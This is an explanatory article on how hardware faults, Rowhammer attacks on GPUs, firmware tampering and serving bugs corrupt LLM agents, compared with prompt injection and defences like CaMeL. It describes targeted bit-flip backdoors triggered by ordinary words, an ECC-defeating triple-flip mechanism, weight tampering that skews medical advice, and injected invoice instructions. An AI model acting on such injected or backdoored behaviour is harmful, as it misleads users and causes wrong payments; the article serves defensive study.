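# Protecting LLM agents against hardware and memory faults that corrupt the model

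## How a corrupted model differs from a manipulated input

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, calls a tool and reads the result. The tools may search a mailbox, change a file or move money. Most work on agent security concerns the text the model reads, because an attacker can hide instructions in an email or a web page. An agent can also go wrong when every input is clean, if something has altered the model itself. In model corruption, a bit flips in the memory that holds the model's numbers, or a chip computes a wrong value, and the agent keeps running with a model that differs from the one its developer released. The flipped bit or defective chip is the fault, and the visible outcome, such as a wrong payment or an unfinished task, is the failure.

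Engineers of large computers have long studied hardware and memory faults, but research on how they affect LLM agents has only begun. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in models that were carrying out agent tasks. In *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) chose which bits to flip so that a shopping agent would favour a vendor of the attacker's choice. Most other studies measure only the effect on a single model output. Their results apply only partly to agents, because an agent acts on a wrong output and its next step starts from the consequences.

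### The agent loop and its memory

Suppose a user asks an assistant that pays bills to pay City Energy 84.20 euros for March. The surrounding program combines this request with standing instructions and a list of tools, and passes the whole text to the model. The model writes a tool call, such as one to look up the supplier's account number. The program runs the tool and appends the result to the text, and the model reads the longer text and writes the next call. This repeats until the payment has gone out. If the assistant makes one tool call every ten seconds, a fault that arises at midnight and is discovered at eight in the morning could have affected 2,880 calls.

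The model in this example has 27 billion weights, the stored numbers that determine how a model behaves. Each weight takes up 16 bits, or two bytes, so together they occupy 54 GB. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the graphics processor (GPU) works through all the weights in a forward pass. According to *VRAM Deep Dive*, by the blogger epheria, a GPU's main memory holds 24 to 80 GB and its largest cache holds 50 to 100 MB. The weights are too large for the cache, so they stay in main memory and the GPU fetches them again for every forward pass. It fetches a flipped bit in main memory along with them each time, whereas a flip in a cached copy lasts only until other data overwrites that copy.

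The second kind of data, after the weights, is the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text. Its size depends on the architecture. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 27B GGUF* page describes a real model of the same size as the one in the example. Of its 64 layers, 16 use full attention, each with 4 key-value heads of 256 numbers. Each token therefore adds 16 × 2 × 4 × 256 = 32,768 numbers, where the 2 counts one key and one value. In a 16-bit format, that is about 66 KB per token, or 3.3 GB when the assistant's text reaches 50,000 tokens. The other 48 layers keep a running state of fixed size. The third kind of data is the intermediate values inside a single forward pass, which the processor overwrites almost at once.

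| Place of the fault | Size in the example | How long the fault lasts | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in GPU memory | 54 GB | Until someone reloads the model | Every conversation on that server |
| KV cache | 3.3 GB at 50,000 tokens | Until the server discards the affected block | The current conversation, and others that open with the same text |
| Intermediate values | Small, constantly overwritten | One computation | The token in progress, and whatever that token leaves behind |

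Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, measured how a fault's duration affects accuracy. They flipped one bit per run in three open models of roughly 4 to 9 billion weights, while the model was reading its prompt. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the models averaged 42.43 percent correct without a fault. A wrong intermediate value lowered this to 40.18 percent, and a wrong weight, which stayed wrong for the rest of the answer, lowered it to 38.23 percent. Flips directly in the KV cache did less harm than flips in weights.

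A brief fault can have lasting effects. If the wrong intermediate value arises while the model is processing the invoice, the model stores a distorted record of the invoice in the KV cache and uses it for every later token. If the wrong value changes a digit in a tool call, all later steps build on text containing the wrong digit. Once the bank has executed the payment, no correction inside the computer will reverse it.

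Different conversations can share parts of the KV cache. Many servers run vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, which by default keeps one shared copy of the cache for any opening text that several requests have in common. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, corrupted such a shared block and sent further requests, 24,000 in all across two models, and found that the damage did not fade. The bill-paying assistant opens every conversation with the same standing instructions, so a flip in that part of the cache would affect each new user until the server evicted the block, and a server does not evict blocks that are in constant use.

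### What one flipped bit does to a number

How much harm a flip does depends first of all on which bit it hits. The example model stores its weights as bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits *e* and seven fraction bits *f*. For ordinary values the number is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f/128).

The weight 0.015625 equals 2⁻⁶. Its sign bit is 0, its exponent field is 121 (01111001 in binary), and its fraction field is 0. Flipping one bit gives the following results.

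| Bit flipped | New field value | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | f = 1 | about 0.01575 |
| Sign bit | s = 1 | −0.015625 |
| Lowest exponent bit | e = 120 | about 0.0078 |
| Highest exponent bit | e = 249 | about 5 × 10³⁶ |

The first change alters one weight among 27 billion by less than one percent, and will usually have no noticeable effect on the sums that follow. The last replaces a small number with one far larger than everything added to it. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) states that, with exponent bits numbered upward from zero, a flip in bit *j* multiplies or divides the value by 2 to the power 2ʲ, while a flip in the fraction has a bounded effect. The factor is 2 for the lowest exponent bit and 2¹²⁸ for the highest. Any weight smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in the highest exponent bit, so flipping that bit always enlarges the weight. If the magnitude is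 between 1 and 2, the flip changes the exponent field to 255, which the format reserves for infinity and for "not a number", a value that spreads through any calculation it enters.

The older float16 format has only five exponent bits, so the worst flip would turn 0.015625 into 1,024, far below 10³⁶. Huang and colleagues found a matching order in practice. Models recovered best from flips in integer formats, followed by float16, 32-bit floating point and bfloat16. Even in float16, the top exponent bit stood out. Flipping it in one intermediate value cut the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini on a set of yes-or-no questions from 84 percent to about 63 percent.

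An 8-bit integer weight behaves differently because it has no exponent. The memory holds a whole number from −128 to 127, and the software multiplies it by a scale that a group of weights shares. With a scale of 1/1024, the weight 0.015625 appears as 16. A flip in the lowest bit makes it 17, or about 0.0166; a flip in the second-highest bit makes it 80, or about 0.078; a flip in the highest bit, which counts for −128, makes it −112, or about −0.109. No flip can move the weight by more than 0.125. (The shared scale is usually a floating-point number itself, and a flip there affects the whole group.)

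A bounded error can still be harmful. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials that each flipped many random bits in OPT-125M, a small model with 8-bit weights. Most trials left the model close to normal, but in 26 its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose above 100, reaching 6,442 in the worst case. The study also traced such breakdowns to single bits that could cause them on their own.

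For an agent, the dangerous bit flips may be those that change a value by a moderate amount. A model with a weight of 5 × 10³⁶ tends to produce gibberish, which a program can reject. In 2,400 trials, Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped each of the 16 bit positions in cached bfloat16 values of an 8-billion-weight model. At 13 positions, the text almost never broke down, and when it changed, it stayed fluent. In one answer, "Helium" became "Oxygen" in an otherwise normal sentence. The same kind of substitution in a payment order could replace one supplier with another.

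### Kinds of fault, and the memory's own protection

A random fault is unintentional, such as a bit flipped by a high-energy particle or a value miscalculated by an ageing chip. A deliberate fault is caused by an attacker, sometimes at a chosen place in the model. Either kind can be transient, affecting one computation before it disappears, or persistent, lasting until someone rewrites the memory or replaces the part. A flipped weight is persistent even if the event that flipped it was brief. A defective arithmetic unit is also persistent, and reloading the model does not fix it.

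Many faults don't change the model's output. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) distinguishes these masked faults from detected errors, which crash the program, and silent data corruption, which makes the output wrong without any warning from the hardware. After a crash, the bill-paying assistant stops until someone restarts it, but after silent data corruption it keeps making payments.

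The usual protection for memory is an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. Three or more flips in the same block can defeat it. ECC also does not cover every GPU or every circuit on the chip, and many cheaper GPUs come with it switched off. An attacker without physical access to the machine may be able to flip bits with Rowhammer, in which a program repeatedly reads selected memory rows until bits change in adjacent rows (*Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, 2026). Researchers have flipped bits in GPU memory this way.

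### Corruption and prompt injection compared

Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. A supplier's invoice might contain a line in white type that tells the assistant to use a new account number. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the weakness to how a model predicts the next token from all the text before it, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Injection therefore works on a model that is exactly as its developer released it. Model corruption changes the weights, the cache or the arithmetic, while the input text remains as it should be.

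Model corruption and prompt injection also differ in who or what can cause them. Anyone who can get a document in front of the agent can attempt an injection, and a skilful one works surprisingly often. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email, disguised as routine personnel business, that succeeded in half of the tests against ChatGPT in 2025. Corruption can happen without an attacker. Someone who wants to cause it needs a way to disturb the hardware, and aiming the fault also requires detailed knowledge of the model. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the architecture and all the weights and can flip chosen bits, but cannot alter the user's prompt. Yamamoto and Matsuura assume the attacker is another customer on the same GPU with ordinary privileges, and they state that nobody has yet shown Rowhammer reaching a chosen cache block.

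An injected instruction works as long as it remains in the text the model reads, so starting a new conversation normally removes it. But the agent may open the same poisoned invoice again, and SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), citing the security firm Check Point, reports that attackers now plant configuration files that agents load in every session. A new conversation does not fix a bit flip in the weights, because it runs on the same weights. It helps with a flip in the KV cache only if it does not reuse the damaged block. To fix the weights, an operator has to reload them from a sound copy, and even that fails if the file on disk is damaged or the chip is defective. Whether a problem survives a new conversation therefore does not show whether the hardware caused it.

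Logs are a better way to distinguish the two. David C recommends recording the model's full input and output together with its tool calls. After an injection, an investigator can find the sentence that caused the error in that record. After corruption, the record shows a correct invoice for 84.20 euros, a correct request and a payment of 842 euros, with nothing in the text to explain the wrong amount. Replaying the logged input on a sound copy of the model can sometimes settle the matter. If the copy makes the same wrong payment, the input is the likely cause, and if it pays 84.20 euros, the running model becomes the suspect. This test requires settings under which the model always gives the same answer to the same input, so one replay proves little if the agent samples its words at random. Yamamoto and Matsuura checked that condition before injecting any fault, and in 60 runs every output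 matched its baseline token for token.

A model can sometimes detect an injection because the suspicious text is in its input, and training can teach it to refuse. OpenAI attributes most failed attacks on ChatGPT to such refusals. A model cannot inspect its own weights this way, and any reasoning about whether it is working properly would depend on those same weights. It can only see the results of its actions. Rubey and colleagues found that after a tool's response showed a failure, agents repaired some of the calls that had broken the tool's required format. But a mistaken payment of 842 euros to a real supplier is correctly formatted, so the bank returns a receipt instead of an error.

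### Injection defences and a corrupted planner

Many agents already have some protection against injection, and their operators may hope that it also covers corruption. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) sort these defences by whether they act on the input, the model, or the system around the model.

Input filters look for malicious text before the model reads it. OpenAI writes that well-developed attacks usually get past them, because recognising such an attack is as hard as recognising a lie. Filters can't detect a flipped weight, because the fault is in the model and not in the input. If the input is a genuine invoice, for example, the filter is right to pass it. Filters help little more when the fault is deliberate. In the attack by Wang and colleagues, the altered model misbehaves only when a trigger word appears, but the trigger can be a word as ordinary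 as "sneakers", which no filter could sensibly block.

Defences in the model work through training. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) presents a dataset that teaches models to prioritise the most trusted of several conflicting instructions. Such training has helped. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05 percent of direct attacks from OpenAI's automated attacker, although attacks through tools and external content succeeded more often. The bill-paying example, however, has no conflicting instructions. The user gives the only instruction, and the corrupted model carries it out wrongly. The learned priority also depends on the weights, so a fault can damage it too.

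System-level defences look more promising, because part of their work happens in ordinary software. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is a prominent example. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A planner model reads the user's request but no untrusted documents, and writes a short program that fixes which tools will run, in what order and under what conditions. An interpreter, which is conventional code, runs the program. When the program needs information from an untrusted document, the interpreter passes the document to a second, quarantined model that has no access to tools and can only return a value, such as an account number. The interpreter labels every value with its source and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a small function that inspects the arguments and their labels and allows or denies the call.

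Suppose the invoice contains a false account number. The quarantined model may well extract it, but the number is labelled "untrusted", and a policy that forbids payments to untrusted recipients stops the call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses an altered recipient address as its example of what CaMeL blocks by design. Now suppose the invoice is correct, but a flipped weight makes the planner write the same false number into its program. Under the labelling rules of Nikolaou and colleagues, a value that the planner itself writes out counts as trusted, so the policy allows the payment to the same wrong account.

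A fault that corrupts the model breaks the assumption that a planner will write a trustworthy plan if it has read only trusted text. Peters-Gill and colleagues make this assumption explicit when they define control-flow integrity, the property that CaMeL guarantees, as the agent's execution staying within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. After a fault, the plan also depends on a flipped bit, but the interpreter still enforces that plan exactly.

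CaMeL copes better when the fault affects only the quarantined model, because it labels that model's output as untrusted and applies the same policies whether an attacker's text or a flipped bit caused the error. But one model can serve as both the planner and the quarantined model, as GPT-5.2 did in the experiments of Peters-Gill and colleagues, and if both roles share one copy of the weights, a single fault affects both. Errors can also spread between agents. When one agent delegates to another, the second treats the first as its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that injected text can cross this boundary and be treated as a user's request. They prevented this by sending untrusted data through a separate channel, and attack success in their tests fell from 12.9 percent without CaMeL to zero. The planner's own words still go through the trusted channel, so a corrupted coordinating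 agent would pass its errors to every agent below it with the full authority of a user.

Checks that test an action itself, rather than where its arguments came from, work whether the input was manipulated or the model was corrupted. A 200-euro limit on single payments stops a payment of 842 euros whatever produced the figure. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service employee whom callers will sometimes deceive, and whose refunds are capped by the company's software. David C likewise emphasizes safeguards that contain no language model. David C also endorses reducing a model's privileges to those of whoever supplied the text, but that rule gives no protection here because the text came from the account holder.

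Checks on the order of actions can also work when the model is corrupted. CaMeLoT, the CaMeL extension described by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the planner's program before any tool runs and compares it with rules such as "no host may be isolated without approval". The researchers took a sound plan for handling a security alert and wrote seven faulty versions by hand, with steps missing or in the wrong order. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The experiment did not involve bit flips, but CaMeLoT checks only the plan, so it would also refuse a plan with the same defect from a corrupted planner. It would miss a wrong amount in an otherwise correct plan, because that breaks no rule about order. Repair is another weakness, because after a refusal CaMeLoT asks the planner for a new plan, which a corrupted planner would write with the same damaged weights.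 If the planner keeps failing, the agent does no harm but also doesn't complete its task.

All of these limits work only if the fault has not affected the code that enforces them and the model cannot rewrite the cap or the list of approved payees. They also do not stop errors within the permitted range. For example, a cap of 200 euros does not block a payment of 94.20 euros that should have been 84.20.

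### Faults that make injection easier

Corruption and injection can also occur together. A model resists injected instructions because training has shaped its weights, and a bit flip can weaken that resistance while leaving the model's other abilities intact. In experiments by Rubey and colleagues, random faults did not have this effect on average, but flipping one pair of bits raised the success rate of injection attacks from 31 to 43 percent without hurting the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. An operator who investigated one of those attacks would find malicious text in the log and could reasonably stop investigating, leaving the damaged weights in memory. Injection test results apply only to the weights that were in memory when the test ran.

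## Deciding which faults the agent must withstand

No operator can guard an agent against every fault, and which faults are realistic depends mostly on where the model runs. A chip may be defective or wear out, the software that serves the model may have a bug, another program on the same GPU may flip bits in the GPU's memory, or an intruder who controls the server may rewrite the model. Operators of large clusters have published good counts of hardware faults, but almost all of them come from training. The only evidence on deliberate attacks comes from demonstrations, which show what an attacker needs but not how often attacks happen.

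### Random faults in large fleets

The largest published count of silent data corruption in LLM work comes from ByteDance. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking system that ran alongside the company's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and confirmed 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Three incidents caused a failure that engineers could have noticed without the system, while in the other 15, training continued with wrong values.

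That is one faulty GPU per 2.7 million GPU-hours, or about 300 years of running a single GPU. At this rate, the owner of one eight-GPU server would wait an average of 38 years for the first case, and the owner of 10,000 GPUs would have a new case every 11 days on average. Meta's figures are of the same order. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Meta training run on 16,000 GPUs in which hardware failed every 2.78 hours and silent corruption accounted for about 1.4 percent of the failures. That is one recognised case per 3.2 million GPU-hours, compared with one incident per 1.9 million at ByteDance.

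The ByteDance rate comes from a fleet in which every GPU had passed strict stress tests before entering service, and engineers removed each faulty one when they found it. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second. In a fleet without such checks, defective GPUs would accumulate.

The defective GPUs would also stay defective. Every incident that Lei and colleagues confirmed was reproducible on the GPU where it had occurred, so they attribute the incidents to lasting hardware faults rather than cosmic rays or other passing disturbances. One GPU passed all its tests after a reboot and failed again a month later. A lasting fault can still cause errors only rarely. When the researchers ran the same small training job 50 times on another faulty GPU, only one run diverged. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters, rerunning on each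 the work that had first raised an alarm. Some GPUs produced errors every time, and others did so about once in 100 million attempts.

This makes acceptance tests a weak defence. According to Zheng and colleagues, the usual stress tests miss more than 60 percent of defective GPUs, because a fault may appear only with particular operations and input values. Lei and colleagues found that the vendor's diagnostic program, which takes hours, caught two of eight machines with known faults. Only a quarter of the cases in the study by Zheng and colleagues were found before deployment, and 40 percent appeared around a year afterwards, so an operator who tests a GPU only on delivery will miss most faults.

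ECC does not help much here, because it protects stored data and most of these faults were in the arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues found no correlation between a GPU's ECC error count and its silent corruptions, and they rule out memory as a source. Lei and colleagues, working at the same company, found one exception. A single bit in a GPU's main memory flipped after the training program saved a value and before it read the value back, and ECC, which should have repaired the error, did not react. One case among eight faulty machines is too few to estimate a rate, but it shows that memory can be corrupted without an error appearing in the ECC log.

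The wrong values usually don't look absurd either. For *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a team that included Nvidia engineers used more than three million simulator hours to simulate permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre GPU. Only 1.01 percent of the silent corruptions were infinity or "not a number", so a program that watches for those two values, as many do, would miss nearly all the corruptions. Fewer than 40 percent of the bit-flip events changed just one bit, so experiments that flip single bits, including most of those in the previous section, imitate memory errors better than defective chips.

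#### Memory errors that the hardware reports

Errors that ECC detects but cannot repair are more frequent than recognised silent errors. Data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked chips next to the processor. *RangeGuard* (2026) cites 72 job interruptions from uncorrectable HBM errors during the 54 days in which Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. That is one interruption every 18 hours across the run and one per 295,000 hours for each GPU, or roughly one every four years for a server with eight GPUs. Errors that ECC does repair are far more common. *RangeGuard* cites a two-year Huawei study of 15,000 accelerators with an older generation of HBM, which averaged 35 memory errors per device per month. Ordinary server memory at ByteDance averaged 0.07, though the two fleets differ too much for a strict comparison.

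An uncorrectable error is usually an availability problem, though if it interrupts the bill-paying assistant halfway through a payment, someone has to check whether the money was sent. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, analysed two and a half years of logs from Delta, a research computer in Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. Memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware, measured by the time between logged errors. The machine's newer recovery mechanisms, such as replacing a faulty memory row with a spare, kept uncorrectable errors from affecting applications about 71 percent of the time. But one memory error that the hardware failed to contain continued for 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it. The logs contain only errors the hardware reported, so the comparison between memory and other parts does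 not cover silent errors.

#### How far the training figures apply to an agent

An agent runs a finished model, which is called inference, and none of these rates was measured during inference. Meta (2025) states that hardware faults significantly affect both training and inference, and that it looks for silent corruption in both, but it gives no separate rate for inference. The operations that failed at ByteDance were mostly matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation, which a model also performs during inference. The same defective GPU may make fewer errors in inference, however. Zheng and colleagues examined four GPUs that multiplied matrices wrongly in some number formats, and all four were correct in the 16-bit formats that most models use for this step. But two of them failed in 8-bit integer arithmetic, which some operators choose to save memory, and Lei and colleagues traced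 one fault to a unit that multiplies matrices in bfloat16, a 16-bit format.

The larger difference is that faults are harder to notice in a deployed agent than in a training run. During training, engineers suspect a fault when the loss suddenly spikes. An agent that serves customers has no loss curve, and a payment corrupted by a fault looks like any other in its log.

### Rowhammer on graphics cards

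Random faults strike arbitrary bits, but Rowhammer lets another program cause bit flips on purpose. Researchers had demonstrated it on ordinary computer memory for a decade before a University of Toronto team brought it to an Nvidia GPU in 2025 with an attack called GPUHammer. The target was an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6, memory common on graphics cards. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* explains that a single flip in the exponent of one weight could cause a massive loss of accuracy. Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards* reports that accuracy fell from 80 percent to 0.1 percent.

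GPUHammer produced few flips, and switching on ECC stopped it. Nvidia made that its main advice in July 2025. Four more attacks followed within about a year. The flip counts in the table come from *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which collected them for the same card with ECC off.

| Attack | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Ruins a model's accuracy |
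| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Full control of the host computer |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Full control of the host, even with its memory protection on |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Full control of the host computer |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Full control of the host, even with ECC on |

The right-hand column matters more to an agent's operator than the middle one. GPUHammer could damage a model only where the memory had weak cells. The later attacks aim their flips at the GPU's page tables, which record where in memory each program's data lies. With the right corruption of his own entry, an attacker gains access to everyone else's data and can write any value anywhere. He then no longer needs to make chosen bits in the weights flip, which is the hard part of a targeted attack on them. Corrupting the entry also takes few flips. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, quotes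 a report that GeForge induced 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and that the demonstration on that card ended with a command line with unrestricted rights on the host.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used such access to alter a single branch in the code of cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic, while it was in GPU memory. The accuracy of the models they tested fell from as much as 80 percent to zero. The weights were unchanged, so checking their fingerprint would not have revealed the fault. The models were not agents, and zero accuracy is easy to notice, but the experiment shows that the code in GPU memory needs protection as well as the weights.

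#### What GPUThor changed about ECC

In GPUThor, the same Toronto group attacked four cards (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000) for 24 hours on each of four memory banks per card. With ECC off, they counted between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per GB. Preparing and carrying out a takeover then took about a minute on every card. It would have taken up to 22 hours at GPUHammer's slower rate of flipping.

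With so many flips, some land close together. According to Lin and colleagues, these cards appear to store one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data, the size of eight bfloat16 weights. Among the roughly 189,000 flips on the four cards, the team found 387 of these 16-byte blocks with two flips and two with three. ECC would have corrected nearly all the other flips. The A5000 had 306 of the blocks with two flips and both of the blocks with three, so cards of the same generation can differ a great deal.

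A triple flip is worse than a double one because the memory can miscorrect it instead of reporting it as uncorrectable. The check bits are chosen so that any two valid blocks, including their check bits, differ in at least four bits. After one flip, the block differs from the original in one bit and from any other valid block in at least three, so the memory can safely restore the original. After two flips, the block may be two bits away from several valid blocks, so the memory has no way to identify the original and reports an uncorrectable error. After three flips, the block may be only one bit away from a different valid block, and the memory handles it as a single flip. It changes a fourth bit, adds one to its count of corrected errors, and returns the wrong data.

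Lin and colleagues saw this happen on a real card when they repeated the attack on an A6000 with ECC on. They recorded 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption across four banks. (The figures of 11 and one in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) are for a single bank attacked for one day.) The silent corruption followed the pattern above, including the fourth flipped bit, and was enough for the researchers to take control of the host.

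Uncorrectable errors occur about once an hour on average, and each one stops every program on the card until somebody resets it. At 94 to one, an attacker who simply keeps hammering with ECC on will mostly cause crashes, and the operator of the bill-paying assistant will know that something is wrong long before a payment changes. But the researchers also showed that an attacker can search for suitable places without causing those crashes. The search took four days on their card, and the attack itself took under two minutes. ECC therefore delays the attacker by days. It is still well worth having, since it stops all four of the earlier attacks in their published form.

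ECC error counts are of limited use as an alarm. A sudden rise can reveal an attack in progress, and the researchers recommend watching for it, but they found that the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then largely stops rising. The counter also records a triple flip as a successful correction.

#### Who is exposed

All these attacks require the attacker to run a program on the target GPU. Ordinary user rights are enough for this, but access to the model through prompts is not. The attacker may be another customer on a shared card, or may have managed to run code on a machine that only one customer uses. The second case is more plausible for agents than for other software, because some agents write and run code as part of their work. If that code can reach the GPU that holds the model, a successful prompt injection could let an attacker run Rowhammer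 on it. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this combination.

The attacks also depend on the type of memory. Lin and colleagues found flips on all four of the cards named above, which use GDDR6 and belong to Nvidia's Ampere generation of 2020. They found none on the cards they tested with HBM or GDDR6X, or on newer cards with GDDR6. Most large commercial models run on data-centre GPUs with HBM, so the present attacks do not reach them, but that may change. GPUHammer produced 16 flips per GB, and within about a year GPUThor produced 114,488 per GB on the same card because the researchers had learned how the card's defences were timed. The GPUBreach paper points out that Nvidia's security notice lists several later generations as possibly affected. The newer types of memory have additional error correction inside the chips, but Rowhammer has already overcome similar error correction in ordinary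 computer memory.

A customer who rents an exposed card may not be able to turn ECC on. In the GPUBreach paper, Lin and colleagues report that two cloud providers rent out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. The GPUThor team rented three of its four cards from a provider that gave customers no way to turn it on. Providers leave ECC off because it takes about 6 percent of the memory on these cards and up to 10 percent of the speed. The 27-billion-weight model in the earlier example needs two 48 GB cards. With ECC on, they would have 90 GB for 54 GB of weights, so memory at least would not be an obstacle.

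### Tampering through the host or firmware

An attacker who already controls the server does not need to flip bits physically, because the program that loads the weights can write to GPU memory, as can other privileged software and devices in the machine. In October 2026, the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated such an attack on an Nvidia platform. Geller (2026) explains in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that an AI server contains many hardware components, and that compromising any one of them could allow an adversary to change the weights.

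The Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) gives the fullest account of the two test cases. In one, the researchers remotely altered weights so that the model gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate medical help. Eclypsium says that the change takes less than a minute, that users notice nothing, and that the approach would also work on other makers' hardware. Two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings.

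Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory access protections block this route. Both companies have a commercial interest here, since Eclypsium sells products that check firmware and hardware, and Nvidia announced a new security platform at the same time. They are also less opposed than the exchange suggests. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), published on Eclypsium's website, presents the demonstration as a joint project with Nvidia. The reply and the demonstration are compatible if the protections work when switched on but many operators have not switched them on. The published accounts do not establish how many operators have left them off.

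An important difference from Rowhammer for operators is that ECC cannot detect the change made in this demonstration. When software writes a new weight to memory in the normal way, the hardware computes new check bits for it, so the block is valid even though its content is wrong. An operator could detect the change only by comparing the weights with a fingerprint of the originals, and that comparison has to run somewhere the intruder does not control. Both test cases concern single answers from a chatbot, but an agent with an equally subtle bias would act on it.

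However, an attacker who controls the server that runs the bill-paying assistant can usually just steal its bank credentials and make the payments directly. Changing the weights makes more sense when the attacker wants to stay hidden for a long time, or when the agent's credentials are on a different machine from the model, as is normal when an agent calls a model over a network.

### Software errors with the same effect

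A bug in the serving software can make a sound model on sound hardware produce wrong output, which the agent cannot distinguish from the effect of a hardware fault. During training, Lei and colleagues' system raised an alarm because two runs of the same computation disagreed. The cause was a program that had written past the end of its own memory area. The opposite confusion is just as common. Zheng and colleagues describe engineers who spent days or weeks looking for a software bug when the problem was a defective GPU. In one case, the GPU had miscalculated a count, which made a correct line of code crash.

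The best-documented case in inference is from Anthropic, which published a postmortem in September 2025 of three bugs that had intermittently degraded its Claude models' answers since August. One bug sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts, and it affected 16 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another, a misconfiguration, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. The third, a compiler error, could drop the most probable token from the list of candidates.

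Nobody had altered the weights in any of the three cases, so a fingerprint check would have passed. Anthropic's own evaluations also missed the problem, partly, the company wrote, because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. This ability to recover makes an agent useful, but it also hides faults from anyone who checks only whether tasks get finished.

For an agent that uses a commercial model, a bug in the serving software is more likely than a defective chip to cause prolonged problems. A bug reaches every server that runs the affected version, whereas a defective chip affects only the requests it processes. The bug affected 16 percent of requests in an hour, while the hardware figure is one faulty GPU in 2.7 million GPU-hours. These figures measure different things, and a single incident at one company is not enough to estimate a rate.

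### Matching the faults to the deployment

The table applies this evidence to four common arrangements. Its last column lists what an operator is able to check.

| Where the model runs | Faults to plan for | Checks the operator can run |
|---|---|---|
| Own hardware | Defective or ageing GPUs, memory errors, software bugs, tampering through host or firmware. Rowhammer only if untrusted code can use the GPU | ECC counts and error logs, fingerprints of weights and code, firmware checks, replay of logged calls on a second machine |
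| GPU shared with other customers | All of the above, and Rowhammer by another customer if the card has GDDR6 | Fingerprints of own weights and replay on another GPU. ECC status only if the provider shows it |
| Rented GPU with a single tenant | As with own hardware, but the provider controls the firmware and sometimes the ECC setting | Usually error logs, fingerprints and replay, but little view of the firmware |
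| Model behind an API | Any fault on the provider's side, with software bugs the most likely | Fixed test prompts at intervals, comparison with another provider's model, checks on the agent's actions |

Avoiding shared GPUs, and so leaving the second row, has the clearest benefit. The GPUThor paper advises against sharing GPUs between customers and against running untrusted code on them, according to The Hacker News. An operator who cannot avoid a shared card can at least ask which memory it has and whether ECC is on.

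How much an operator with its own hardware should spend on protection against silent corruption depends on how many GPUs it runs. If the bill-paying assistant runs day and night on one data-centre GPU, the chance that the GPU becomes defective in a given year is about 0.3 percent at ByteDance's rate. Running every step twice to guard against that would double the computing bill, and a cap on payments would probably be better value. A company with 1,000 GPUs should expect about three to become defective each year. It needs a routine for finding them, because each may keep producing occasional errors until it is taken out of service.

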